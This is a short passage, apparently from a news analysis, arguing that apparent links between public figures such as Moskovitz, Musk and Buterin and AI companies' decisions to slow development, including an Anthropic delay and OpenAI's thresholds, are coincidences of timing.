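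Other apparent links are only coincidences of timing. Moskovitz publicly asked Anthropic to slow down 11 days before it announced the delay, but Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September. Musk endorsed the September essay after it came out and is not known to have influenced it. Buterin wrote in July that people should agree in advance on the signs that would justify slowing AI down. OpenAI's thresholds slightly resemble his proposal, but he wanted the whole world to decide, while OpenAI was addressing a handful of companies.
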